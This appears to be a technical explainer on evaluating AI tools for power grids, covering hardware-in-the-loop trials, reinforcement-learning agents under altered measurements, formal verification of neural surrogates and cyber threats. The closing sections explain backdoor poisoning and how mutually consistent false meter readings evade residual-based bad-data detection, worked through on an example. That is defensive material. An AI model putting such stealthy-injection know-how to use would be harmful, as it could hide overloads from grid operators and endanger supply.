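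Before building the neural network, the researchers trained two simple linear controllers to imitate an optimiser, one with a stability condition and one without. Both kept the first dip in frequency within the limit, but the frequency then began to diverge under the controller trained without the condition. Both would have passed an acceptance test that checked only the lowest frequency in the first few seconds.

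The neural network's stability guarantee applies to a linear model with four variables, so Kamal and colleagues also tested the controller in a more realistic, nonlinear simulation of a 33-node grid. After a sudden imbalance of 0.75 MW, the frequency fell to about 59.5 Hz, compared with 59.35 Hz without the controller. This left hardly any margin, since the safety limit was also 59.5 Hz. On the simpler model, some runs dipped slightly below the limit because the network didn't copy the optimiser perfectly. The Lyapunov proof doesn't rule this out because it concerns whether the frequency settles, not how far it falls first.

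The researchers also ran two of the controllers at once, without communication between them. Both generators stayed within the limit in every simulated disturbance, but the proof doesn't cover this case, and the researchers tested only two controllers together. The proof's equations also leave out a rule, added for the detailed simulation, that sets very small commands to zero. That rule caused a visible jump in the turbine's power. Engineers often add such rules late in a project, and each time they do, they should check whether the proof still applies.

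### Connecting real equipment to a simulated grid

For an inverter, a hardware-in-the-loop test works as follows:

1. The simulator calculates the voltage at the point where the inverter would connect.
2. An amplifier applies that voltage to the real inverter.
3. Sensors measure the current that the inverter produces.
4. The simulator uses this current to calculate the next voltage.

The simulator has to run in real time, so if its time step is 50 microseconds, it has 50 microseconds to finish each calculation. Engineers call this method power hardware-in-the-loop because the equipment exchanges power with the amplifier, not just control signals.

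Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* (2026) describes such a trial. The software forecasts demand and available power, then coordinates inverters, batteries and other devices to keep voltage near its target. After testing it in simulation, engineers at the US government laboratory connected it to commercial inverters and battery hardware. A real-time simulator produced rapid voltage swings and changed the grid's condition quickly enough that the software had to keep updating its instructions.

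The team also checked whether the software still worked when messages arrived late or data links slowed down. Rachid Darbali-Zamora, an engineer on the project, said that simulations capture the grid's dynamics but don't really capture communication problems. A programmer can add a delay to a simulation, as in the inverter example, but has to guess how long it will be, while tests on real equipment include the equipment's actual delays.

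The engineers then moved to two sites in Lubbock, Texas: a wind research facility and a university microgrid that includes a data centre. They ran the system for one day with the controller and one day without it. Voltage at the site is typically about 5 per cent too high, and the controller brought it closer to the target.

This is encouraging, but Sandia National Laboratories gives no figure for the improvement. Weather and demand also differ from day to day, so the controller may not account for all of the improvement. Switching the controller on and off in random order over several weeks would separate its effect from those of weather and demand. In the laboratory, engineers can avoid this problem by replaying an identical disturbance with and without the controller.

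A laboratory running a hardware test may have room for only two or three real inverters, while the street being studied has dozens. The simulator has to represent the rest, so the result depends on how accurately it models them. The amplifier and sensors also add a small delay, which can cause oscillations that would never occur on the real grid. Engineers have to rule out this delay as the cause before they attribute oscillations to the controller.

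### Giving an agent altered measurements

Stable outputs matter most for tools that recommend switching. Many of these tools use reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its choices to increase it.

Much of this research uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French transmission operator RTE. It advances in five-minute steps, and its test grids range from 5 to 118 substations, according to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). An agent can switch lines, rearrange the connections inside a substation or change generators' output. In *RL2Grid*, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) explain that a line disconnects if it stays overloaded for more than two steps, and that a run ends if part of the grid splits off or demand goes unmet.

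*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) used Grid2Op to test how an agent copes with wrong information. The tests altered the measurements the agent received but left the simulated grid alone, so the grid's performance could worsen only if the agent made different decisions. The paper averaged the results over 35 runs of up to 8,064 steps (four weeks) each on a 14-bus grid.

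The EU's AI Act doesn't specify how to measure robustness. Tjhay and colleagues propose several measures, including these:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Reward lost | Total reward with correct measurements minus total reward with altered ones |
| Actions changed | Number of steps at which the agent chooses a different action |
| Similarity | How closely a changed action resembles the original, from 0 to 1 |
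| Steps survived | Number of steps before the grid fails |
| Recovery | Time from the start of a decline to its lowest point, and from there to the next peak |

The tests altered the agent's readings in three ways. The first imitated broken meters with random faults that left readings missing or incorrect for half an hour on average. The second made small, calculated changes to the readings at every step. In the third and hardest test, another learning program, trained to reduce the agent's reward, chose the alterations.

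| Alteration | Reward and steps survived, compared with normal | Actions changed per 1,000 steps | Similarity of changed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random faults, 20% chance of a new one per step | Both above 90% | 6.1 | 0.005 |
| Random faults, 80% chance | Both above 90% | 26.6 | 0.004 |
| Small calculated changes | Both above 90% | 1.7 | 0.240 |
| Changes chosen by a trained program | Both below 30% | 53.4 | 0.025 |

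The agent earned the same reward with broken meters, but it took more actions to do so. On a real grid, those extra actions would wear out switches and take up operators' time.

The trained program changed only twice as many actions as the heavier random faults did, yet the grid survived less than a third as long. The number of changed decisions is therefore a poor measure of harm, because one wrong action at a critical moment can do more damage than dozens on a quiet night. Random faults rarely coincide with such a moment, so a tool that has passed only random tests may still be fragile. Cyber security testing would need to establish whether an intruder could exploit this.

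Recovery was slow in every case. On average, reward took 35 to 40 hours to reach its lowest point and another 33 to 44 hours to climb to its next peak. Tjhay and colleagues also tracked how closely the grid's state resembled its state in an undisturbed run. This similarity took about 24 to 28 hours to recover from its lowest point after random faults, compared with 88 hours after the trained program's changes.

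Recovery figures are easy to misread because a grid that has failed can't recover. The trained program had the fewest declines in reward per 1,000 steps (0.38), perhaps because many runs ended before a second decline could begin. A buyer should read recovery times alongside the number of steps survived.

The tests covered one agent on one small grid, with no operator to reject strange recommendations. The researchers haven't yet set pass marks for their measures but plan to do so with the people who make the decisions. Meanwhile, an operator can run a simpler check by rerunning the tool many times for each recommendation, with the readings shifted at random within the meters' stated accuracy. If the recommendation changes, a power flow calculation shows whether the alternatives are equally good. The tool should fail the test if any of them is unsafe.

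### Learned agents and simple rules

Marchesini and colleagues built RL2Grid on Grid2Op to let researchers compare agents on the same tasks. They tested general-purpose learning methods alone and combined with simple rules drawn from operators' practice. Under one rule, the agent does nothing unless a line is loaded above 95 per cent of its capacity. The other rule also returns the grid to its original layout, one substation at a time, once all the lines are below that level.

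The score is the share of a simulated month that the grid survives, so 1 means the whole month. These are the results for two of the methods, known as PPO and DQN:

| Grid | Method | Agent alone | With the rule to do nothing | With the rule to restore the layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | PPO | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 14 substations | DQN | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 36 substations, random line losses | PPO | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
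| 36 substations, random line losses | DQN | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 118 substations, random line losses | PPO | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 118 substations, random line losses | DQN | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

The rules helped in every row, even though the agents that used them completed fewer training steps within the 48-hour limit. On the small grid, doing nothing worked better than restoring the layout, but on the larger grids, restoring it worked better. Even there, the best agent kept the grid running for only about eight days. These agents chose from just 50 switching actions, which the researchers had preselected because they tended to keep the grid running. A single large substation can have more than 65,000 possible configurations.

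The table doesn't show whether a learned agent is better than simple rules, because Marchesini and colleagues didn't run the rules without an agent. A buyer should ask for that comparison. A simple rule might do nothing until a line reaches 95 per cent, then pick the best of a few standard actions. If it keeps the grid running for as long as the agent does, the operator might as well use the rule, which is easier to check.

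Survival can also overstate how secure a grid is, because a grid can last the month with overloaded lines or spend most of it one failure away from collapse. RL2Grid's random line losses test some contingencies, but N-1 security requires checking them all, which the paper lists as a future improvement. RL2Grid also reports tests of one method with penalties for overloads or for failing to supply customers. This method did badly even on the small grid, and its overloads were worse than those of agents without the penalty. Adding a safety limit to an agent's training therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within it.

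Simple rules can have poor output stability too. For example, a rule might switch the agent on when a line's measured loading reaches 95 per cent and off when it drops below that. If the true loading is steady at 95 per cent and the meter is accurate to half a per cent, the reading will cross the threshold repeatedly, and the rule will keep switching the agent on and off. The usual remedy is to use two thresholds, so that the agent starts acting at 95 per cent and stops only when the loading falls below, say, 90 per cent. A test with a steady load and a noisy meter would reveal the problem in minutes.

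### When more operators use AI

In RAND's simulations, a grid's performance slipped as more operators adopted AI. The simulations come from a working paper by Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, which models the grid as a game between companies that generate power and companies that buy it for groups of customers. Each company earns more by serving its own interests, but all of them lose if supply and demand don't match.

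At each step, the model picks one company at random to change its plan. It chooses an action a with probability

Pr(a) = exp(T × u(a)) / Σ exp(T × u(a′))

where u(a) is the company's payoff from that action, T sets how strongly it favours high payoffs, and the sum covers every action open to it. Good actions are the most likely, but a company occasionally makes a bad choice.

The researchers modelled four possible benefits of AI, one at a time: a wider choice of actions, faster decisions, more reliable communications and a greater chance of picking the best action. They ran each case 50 times for 1,000 steps, with between one and twelve AI users on each side of the market. Only the wider choice of actions caused the slip. In that case, companies with AI could choose any level of generation or demand, while those without it could choose only levels close to their current one.

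As AI users became more common, the grid improved faster at first, but more runs then fell into a much worse state and stayed there. The size of the possible mistakes explains this result. If a company without AI can change its output by at most 10 MW at a time, a bad choice does little harm, and the next company can correct it. If a company with AI wrongly cuts its output by 400 MW, companies without AI would need at least 40 moves to make up the difference.

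In the model, operators without AI steadied the grid because they could make only small mistakes. RAND's plain-language summary blames confusion among these operators, but the model doesn't include any confusion.

The model is also too simple to predict what would happen on a real grid, since it has no line limits, overloads or cascading failures. Tapia and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce the published model they built on, and in their version some runs fell into the worse state even before they added any difference between companies with and without AI. Their text is inconsistent about whether the last stable case had three or six AI users of each type, so it provides no usable threshold. They also tested each benefit separately, so they didn't examine a tool that both considers more actions and makes fewer mistakes, which a buyer would presumably want.

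A limit on how far a tool may move in one step is still worth testing. When the researchers also restricted companies with AI to nearby actions, the runs settled into a stable state, though a less valuable one than the grid reached with only a few unrestricted AI users. An operator could look for a suitable limit by simulating more and more copies of a tool on a grid with realistic line limits. RAND wants regulators to set up "sandboxes" where companies can test AI before they connect it to the grid. A sandbox would have to run several companies' tools at once to catch this kind of failure.

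## Proving limits on worst-case behaviour

Sandboxes, like backtests and hardware trials, cover only the cases that someone runs. A neural network can give good answers at two tested inputs and a bad one somewhere between them. Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues (2022), in *Closing the Loop*, point out that a test score is purely statistical and doesn't show how a model behaves at inputs outside the test. Engineers also can't test every combination of inputs. For a model with ten inputs, trying every combination of ten values per input would take 10 billion runs. A standard 57-bus test grid has 42 loads, and trying every combination of just their highest and lowest values would take 2⁴² runs, or about 4.4 trillion.

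A worst-case guarantee is a proved bound on how wrong a model can be for any input in a defined range. It differs from a statistical guarantee, which holds for a stated share of cases and needs checking during live operation. Testing can miss the worst case, so the largest error it finds is only a lower limit on the true worst case. The proved bound is an upper limit, and when the two are close, engineers know the worst case almost exactly.

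Much of the research on grids concerns surrogates for optimal power flow, the search for the cheapest safe generator settings. A surrogate takes the demand at every bus as input and returns the settings almost at once. Settings that are slightly too expensive on average lose the operator a little money, but a single badly wrong result may overload a line, so the operator needs to know how large that overload could be.

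### Bounding a two-neuron network by hand

The networks in this research consist mainly of one simple part. A neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, to get a number z. It then outputs max(0, z), which means that it passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. Here is a network with two neurons and one input, x, between 0 and 1:

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5)

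The second neuron outputs zero up to x = 0.5, so f(x) = x. Above 0.5, it cancels any further rise, so f(x) stays at 0.5. The true range of the output is therefore 0 to 0.5.

Nobody can draw the graph of a network with a hundred inputs, so a verifier (a program that proves such bounds) calculates with ranges instead. The simplest method is interval arithmetic. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and the second's lies between 0 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic therefore puts the difference between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1. These bounds are correct, but the range is three times as wide as the true one. The lower bound combines the first neuron's output at x = 0 with the second's output at x = 1, and x can't have both values at once.

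Splitting the input range reduces this error, because x can vary less within each piece. The verifier bounds each piece separately and combines the results.

| Equal pieces | Proved range of f(x) |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 |
| 4 | 0 to 0.75 |
| 8 | 0 to 0.625 |

If the output had to stay below 0.8, four pieces would be enough to determine whether it does, but one or two would not. Splitting soon requires a lot of computation, though. Halving the range of each of 42 loads once produces 4.4 trillion pieces, so practical methods need either better bounds or a careful choice of what to split.

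### Encoding the network exactly

One such method turns the whole network into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron gets a switch, b, which is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on. Four conditions then tie its output, a, to its input, z:

a ≥ 0

a ≥ z

a ≤ z_max × b

a ≤ z − z_min × (1 − b)

Here z_min and z_max are lower and upper limits on z, with z_min below zero and z_max above it. When b is 0, the first and third conditions force a to be 0. When b is 1, the second and fourth force a to equal z. The conditions therefore reproduce the neuron exactly. For the second neuron in the example, z_min is −0.5 and z_max is 0.5.

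The proof then takes four steps:

1. Interval arithmetic, or something tighter, supplies z_min and z_max for every neuron.
2. Engineers write down the conditions for all the neurons and the permitted range of every load.
3. They define a violation, such as the amount by which the flow on a line exceeds its limit, and tell a solver to make it as large as possible.
4. The solver tries the switches in both positions, and abandons any branch in which even an optimistic estimate falls short of the worst violation found so far.

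If the solver finishes, it returns the exact worst case and the pattern of demand that causes it, which engineers can confirm with an ordinary power flow calculation. If they stop the solver early, they still get an upper limit on the worst case, which may be loose. A network with 150 undecided neurons has about 10⁴⁵ combinations of switch settings, so the method is practical only when the solver can rule out nearly all of them without checking them one by one.

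### Propagating bounds

Bound propagation is faster because it replaces each undecided neuron with two straight lines, one that is never below the neuron's output and one that is never above it. In the example, max(0, x − 0.5) is never more than 0.5x and never less than α(x − 0.5), where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Subtracting these lines from x gives

0.5x ≤ f(x) ≤ x − α(x − 0.5)

The left side is never below 0. The right side rises to 1 if α is 0, but equals 0.5 everywhere if α is 1. A good choice of α therefore proves the exact range without splitting, because the lines keep the dependence on x that intervals lose.

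A verifier called α,β-CROWN applies this idea through many layers, adjusts the slopes to tighten the bounds, and splits the problem if the bounds are still too loose. It can split at the point where a neuron switches on, since the neuron's output is a straight line on either side, or it can split the input range. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) uses the verifier with input splitting to check proofs of dynamic stability, and notes that the bounds tend to tighten after each split.

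*GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis, 2023) compared the two methods on a network of 1,000 neurons that sets the generators on a 300-bus grid. Each load could vary by 25 per cent in either direction, and each method had to determine whether any generator setting could exceed its limit. With the real limits, α,β-CROWN found a violation in about 6 seconds and Gurobi, a mixed-integer solver, found one in 35. With the limits raised by 20 per cent, α,β-CROWN proved in 18 seconds that no violation was possible, while Gurobi had not finished after an hour.

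A method can fail to prove that a neural network is safe even when it is. On a four-bus grid, Chevalier and his co-authors checked whether a neural network's plans respected line limits after the loss of any one line. The exact method proved the network safe in all six versions of the test, but bounds computed without splitting the problem into smaller cases proved it in only two. A four-bus grid is far too small to show that the method can check N-1 security on a real grid.

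### From security classifiers to dispatch

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) brought exact encoding to power systems in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*. They studied networks that screen grid states by labelling them "safe" or "unsafe". On a nine-bus grid with a wind farm, one network labelled 97.8 per cent of test cases correctly. The researchers then used a solver to look for small changes to each case that would flip its label. Some of these changes did make a safe state unsafe, so a conventional calculation had to determine which new labels were wrong. Changes of up to 10 per cent of an input's range produced a wrong label in 2.9 per cent of the test cases.

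The researchers found 1,152 such inputs near the training cases, added them to the training data and retrained the network. Its accuracy rose to 99.5 per cent, and the share of test cases with a wrong label nearby fell to 0.9 per cent. A failed proof attempt can therefore still be useful, because each counterexample shows the developer where more training data would help.

Another result from the same grid shows that proving a network's label is consistent doesn't prove that the label is correct. Starting from the lowest generation and load, the solver proved that the label stayed "safe" for any change of up to 32.7 per cent of each input's range. Dense sampling with the conventional calculation put the edge of the truly safe region at 31.7 per cent. Between those two limits, the network labelled some unsafe states as safe.

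Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) applied the method in *Learning Optimal Power Flow* to surrogates for DC optimal power flow, which uses the simplified power flow formula. Each load could vary separately between 60 and 100 per cent of its maximum. For each grid, they compared the largest violations in 100,000 sampled cases, including the training data, with the proved worst cases. The figures are averages over five networks, in megawatts beyond the limit.

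| Buses | Generators, worst sampled | Generators, proved worst | Lines, worst sampled | Lines, proved worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 39 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 162 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 180.0 | 974.1 |
| 300 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

A laptop took an average of 3.4 minutes to tighten the limits on the neurons and 1.4 minutes to solve for the worst cases. The abstract describes the proved violations as up to ten times the sampled ones, but in the results the average ratio is 6.7 and the ratio for lines on the 118-bus grid is 32.7. The average error in the generator settings on that grid was only 0.31 per cent, yet the worst pattern of demand would push a generator past its limit by 998 MW, equal to 24 per cent of the grid's maximum demand.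 The 57-bus result proves that no demand in the range leads to an overloaded line, which is the kind of result an operator would hope for.

Sampling missed the worst cases because they lay at the edges of the input range. The 118-bus grid has 99 loads. If they vary independently, a random sample has a one in 10²⁰ chance of putting even 20 particular loads in the outermost tenth of their ranges. Developers can reduce the worst cases by training a network on a wider range of loads than it will receive in use. When Venzke and colleagues checked their networks only for loads between 68 and 92 per cent, every worst case on the three grids fell to less than a fifth of its original size.

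One of their shortcuts may weaken the proofs. To reduce the number of switches, they fixed every neuron that was always on or always off in the samples, 57 per cent of the total on average. An input between the samples could still switch one of those neurons. Unless the calculated limits on z rule that out, the proof doesn't cover that input, and the true worst case could be larger. Buyers should ask whether the neurons in a proof were fixed because of calculated limits or because of samples.

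Exact proofs also become slow as the grid or the input range grows. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, calculated the most a surrogate's plan could cost above the cheapest plan, including a penalty for overloaded lines. Each load could vary independently by 5 per cent, and all loads could also rise or fall together. On a 300-bus grid, the proof took 63 seconds when the loads varied only independently and almost three hours when they could also move together by 5 per cent. On a 1,354-bus grid, the solver never finished within six hours. For the widest input range on that grid, it had found a case that cost an extra $579,000 but had proved only that the extra cost could not exceed $236 million.

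A fast search that repeatedly moves towards worse inputs found a nearly equal case, at $571,000, in 76 seconds. This kind of search is a good first step for a developer who only wants to know whether a model has a serious fault. It can't show that a model is sound, because it can miss the worst case. On the 300-bus grid, with a common movement of 5 per cent, it stopped at $572,000 when the true worst case was $651,000.

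### Training against the worst case

*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) used the full AC equations and made the proof part of training. Ordinary training reduces a network's errors on sampled cases. Here the training program also used bound propagation to calculate an upper limit on the violation, valid for every demand in the range, and adjusted the network to reduce both the errors and this limit. It began with voltages and currents and added generator limits later. Power is voltage multiplied by current, so tighter bounds on those two also tighten the bound on power.

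After training, the researchers used α,β-CROWN to search by repeated halving for the smallest limit they could prove. Suppose the worst violation is known to lie between 0 and 8. The verifier first proves that it never exceeds 4. It then tries 2 and finds a counterexample with a violation of 2.6. Next it tries 3.3, halfway between 2.6 and 4, and runs out of time. The search treats the timeout as a failure and continues above 3.3, but 4 remains the proved limit until the verifier proves a smaller one. After a timeout, the true worst case may be well below the final limit.

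The researchers tested two kinds of network. One predicts the voltage at every bus, and simple formulas then give every line flow and generator output. These are its worst voltage violations, as multiples of the nominal voltage, with loads between 60 and 100 per cent of their nominal values:

| Buses | Ordinary training: worst of 5,000 tests | Ordinary training: proved limit | Worst-case training: worst of 5,000 tests | Worst-case training: proved limit | Hours of training, ordinary and worst-case |
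|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 1.4 and 1.6 |
| 118 | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 1.3 and 1.5 |
| 300 | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 5.9 and 8.0 |
| 793 | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 19.9 and 28.3 |

The search for these limits stopped after 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the larger ones. Worst-case training cut the proved limit for the 793-bus grid from 53 times the nominal voltage to 0.35 times, but took 42 per cent longer. It also raised the network's worst violation in the tests from 0.01 to 0.05, so a buyer who looked only at test results would have chosen the network with the much weaker guarantee.

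The very large limits mostly reflect precision the verifier lost while computing bounds through the network, rather than observed errors. For the 793-bus network with ordinary training, the proved limit on generator violations was 382,000 MW, or 29 times the grid's nominal demand, while the worst violation in the tests was 75 MW. Worst-case training reduced the proved limit to 466 MW.

Giraud and colleagues describe these as the first large AC surrogates for which anyone has verified all the operating limits. They proved an upper bound on the size of every kind of violation, but most of those bounds are above zero. The 57-bus grid is the only one for which they proved that no line could be overloaded. For the 793-bus grid, they proved only that voltage would be outside its permitted band by no more than 35 per cent of nominal, whereas operators normally aim to stay within 5 or 10 per cent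 of nominal. Generator settings are easier to correct, because a line of code can cut any setting back to the generator's limit, though another generator then has to make up the difference. Operators cannot control line flows directly in this way.

The other kind of network predicts only generator settings, and a conventional power flow calculation works out the rest. Its guaranteed bounds on generator voltage violations were tighter, at most 0.1 times nominal voltage and zero on the 118-bus grid. But the verifier can't trace bounds through an iterative calculation, so there was no proof for line flows. In tests on the 300-bus grid, this network had larger line violations than the one that predicts voltages. It was also slower, running 40 to 140 times as fast as the conventional optimiser, compared with 6,780 to 60,397 times for the network that predicts voltages.

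### Errors that cancel across buses

The network that predicts voltages has another weakness: the loads its voltages imply at each bus may differ from the real ones, and a system-wide average can hide these errors. Suppose that two towns each use 100 MW. A generator in the first town supplies both, and a line with a limit of 90 MW carries power to the second. If the network's voltages imply loads of 115 MW in the first town and 85 MW in the second, the total is right and the line appears to carry a safe 85 MW, but it actually carries 100 MW and is overloaded.

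On the 793-bus grid, the network with worst-case training matched total active demand to within 1.3 per cent on average, close to the 1 per cent that Giraud and colleagues consider acceptable. The average error at individual loads was 15.1 per cent. For reactive power, the average error was 2.5 per cent for the total and 28 per cent at individual loads. Ordinary training gave a smaller error at individual loads, 10.5 per cent for active power, so on this grid worst-case training gave a better guarantee but located the demand less accurately.

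This also means that the line-flow proofs apply only to the grid state that the network's voltages describe, in which the loads differ slightly from the real ones. The same generator settings will produce different flows with the real loads, so an operator should run a power flow calculation with those loads before using the settings.

Lines with very low reactance make the problem worse, because a small voltage error on them implies a large error in the flow. Giraud and colleagues give the example of a line with a reactance of 0.0002 units, where a voltage error of 0.01 becomes a current error of about 50.

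The training program reduced the average proved violation, so it could leave a few violations large. On the 118-bus grid, more than 70 per cent of the generator limits ended with a proved violation below 0.5 per cent of the generator's capacity, but one generator still had a proved violation of 10.8 per cent. Acceptance criteria should therefore set a maximum for each bus, line and generator as well as an average for the grid.

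### What the proofs leave open

Every proof depends on the chosen input range. Venzke and colleagues stopped at 100 per cent of maximum load because the optimal power flow problem often had no solution above it, but an emergency may well fall in the region they left out. A range can also be too wide. If every load varies separately, the worst case may have one district at full demand and its neighbour at 60 per cent on the same hot evening, which may never happen. The study by Chen and co-authors gives the loads a common movement, which is closer to the effect of real weather. Since an exact solver returns the worst input, engineers can judge whether it is plausible. If it isn't, they can add a condition that excludes it and run the proof again.

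The proofs for optimal power flow also assume a fixed grid layout. If a line is out for maintenance, the same generator settings produce different flows, and the operator needs a new proof for the new layout. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (2025) addresses neural networks for grids whose lines switch in and out. Retraining a network also invalidates the old proof, because it changes the weights.

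The equations used in a proof may be wrong. A proof based on DC power flow doesn't cover voltage, and an AC proof that uses an incorrect line reactance holds for a grid with that reactance rather than for the real one. A proof based on Entergy's narrower models in Louisiana would have the same problem.

### Checking each answer instead

In *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025) doubt that proofs over a whole input range are the right way to decide whether to adopt a surrogate. They consider such proofs computationally demanding and "overly pessimistic", because a model that is nearly always good can be rejected over one rare input. They propose checking each answer as the model produces it.

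One method uses a neural network to propose a plan and a second network to calculate a lower bound on the cost of any valid plan, using a standard result in optimisation called duality. If the proposed plan costs $102,000 and the lower bound is $101,000, the plan costs at most 1 per cent more than the cheapest valid plan. If the second network is inaccurate, the bound is looser but still valid. When the gap between the plan's cost and the bound is larger than the operator allows, a conventional solver takes over.

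On a 9,241-bus grid with 240,000 test cases, this method was about 925 times as fast as the conventional solver alone, with every plan guaranteed to be within 1 per cent of the lowest cost. With a guarantee of 0.5 per cent, it was only 64 to 82 times as fast, because more cases went to the solver. An operator would also want to know how often cases go to the solver on the most difficult days, because if most fail the check during an emergency, the tool slows down when speed matters most.

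The approach works when a check takes little computation. A controller that must act within milliseconds may have no time for a fallback, so a proof over the whole range is much more valuable there. Klamkin and colleagues also guarantee only the cost, in a DC model that allows overloads at a high penalty cost. A small gap means the plan can contain little avoidable overload in that model, but it doesn't show that voltages are acceptable, so the operator still has to run a full AC power flow before using the plan.

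## Testing resistance to attack

A worst-case guarantee holds only if nobody has tampered with the model or its inputs. If an intruder falsifies the meter readings, even a surrogate with a perfect guarantee will produce a sound plan for the wrong grid state. Cybersecurity tests estimate how much damage an attacker could do by making the tool fail at a moment of their choosing.

*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) cites the attacks on Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016, when digital intrusions led to large physical outages. In August 2026, US agencies warned of an "active threat" to Siemens industrial controllers (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). The intruders were using AI-written scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, to search for controllers exposed to the internet.

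### What an attacker could reach

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can reach. For a grid tool it should cover at least five targets.

| Target | Possible harm | What the defender tests | Evidence that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model learns a false or hidden rule | Whether a model retrained on independently checked records gives the same answers | A traceable origin for every record, and an explanation for each difference |
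| Live measurements | The tool gives the right answer for the wrong grid | False readings, both contradictory and consistent, on an isolated copy | Share detected, and the overloads that the rest would hide |
| The model | An intruder alters it, or copies it and rehearses attacks in private | Attempts to change the file or reconstruct the model from its answers | Blocked attempts, and a file identical to the approved one |
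| Supplier's updates | One bad update reaches many customers | An altered update, offered to a test system | The system refuses it, and every genuine update passes the acceptance tests again |
| Link to control equipment | False commands reach breakers, generators or batteries | Attempts to reach that equipment from the tool's own server | No route exists, or fixed limits stop every harmful command |

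A bad update can do more harm than N-1 security covers, because it could disturb dozens of battery controllers within a minute.

### Poisoned training data

Poisoning means corrupting the records a model learns from. The hardest kind to find is a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a particular pattern, called a trigger, appears in its input. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested backdoors in models that classify small images of handwritten digits and clothing. The triggers worked 97 to 100 per cent of the time. On the digits, the models' accuracy on clean images changed by at most 1.15 percentage points.

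These were image models, but a tester would face the same difficulty on a grid. If a trigger occurs by chance in one input in a million, a test on 10,000 ordinary cases has about a 1 per cent chance of including it. But an attacker can make it appear on the hottest evening of the year. A low failure rate in testing puts no limit on the failure rate in service, because the attacker decides how often the trigger occurs.

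Randomly corrupting training data is a poor substitute for a deliberate attack. Islam and Shihavuddin (2026), in *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, randomly reversed up to 20 per cent of the labels used to train several grid attack detectors. Average scores changed by at most about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows only that the detectors tolerate careless labelling, though a supplier could present it as resistance to poisoning.

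Better evidence comes from tracing the data. In 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners recommended recording where data comes from and using digital signatures, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026). A signature shows that nobody has changed a record since someone signed it, but the original meter reading could still be wrong, so the operator still needs to compare samples with an independent source.

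### False readings that agree with one another

Control rooms already have a defence against wrong measurements. After state estimation, bad-data detection compares each reading with the value that the estimated state implies. The gap is called the residual. The usual test squares each residual, divides it by the square of the meter's normal error and adds up the results:

J = Σ (rᵢ / σᵢ)²

A large J means that the readings contradict one another by more than ordinary meter noise would explain.

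Consider again the city that imports power over two lines, each with a limit of 1,000 MW. Each line carries 550 MW, local power stations supply 1,100 MW, and demand is 2,200 MW. Suppose four meters measure the two line flows, local generation and demand, each with a typical error of 10 MW. The two line flows plus local generation must equal demand.

If an intruder changes one line's reading to 450 MW, the supply readings add up to 2,100 MW and differ from demand by 100 MW. State estimation spreads the gap equally, adjusting each of the four readings by 25 MW, so J is 4 × (25/10)² = 25. With four meters and one equation linking them, a test with a 1 per cent false alarm rate has a threshold of about 6.6. J is above the threshold, so the test raises an alarm.

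Suppose that each line appears to carry 450 MW and demand appears to be 2,000 MW. Those figures add up exactly, so J is zero. In the contingency study, if one line failed, the other would carry 900 MW, although it would really carry 1,100 MW. Frequency is normal because real generation matches real demand. The evening looks quiet and the grid looks N-1 secure, so the operator leaves the gas turbine off.

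Real grids have far more meters, including some at the far ends of those lines, and an intruder would have to keep all the relevant ones consistent. The underlying weakness is the same, though. In the simplified linear model, the readings are z = Hx plus noise, where x is the state of the grid and H describes how each reading depends on it. If the false readings correspond to a shift c in the state, the estimate shifts by c as well, and the residual becomes

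(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

where x̂ is the original estimate. The right-hand side is the residual from before the attack. When Hoque and colleagues simulated this on a 14-bus grid, the attack changed the residual by about 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

The full AC equations make such attacks harder, because a change that is consistent in the linear model generally leaves traces. But *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows that readings close enough to some physically possible state can pass the test even if the attacker lacks a detailed model of the grid. The false estimate can then enter dispatch and contingency studies.

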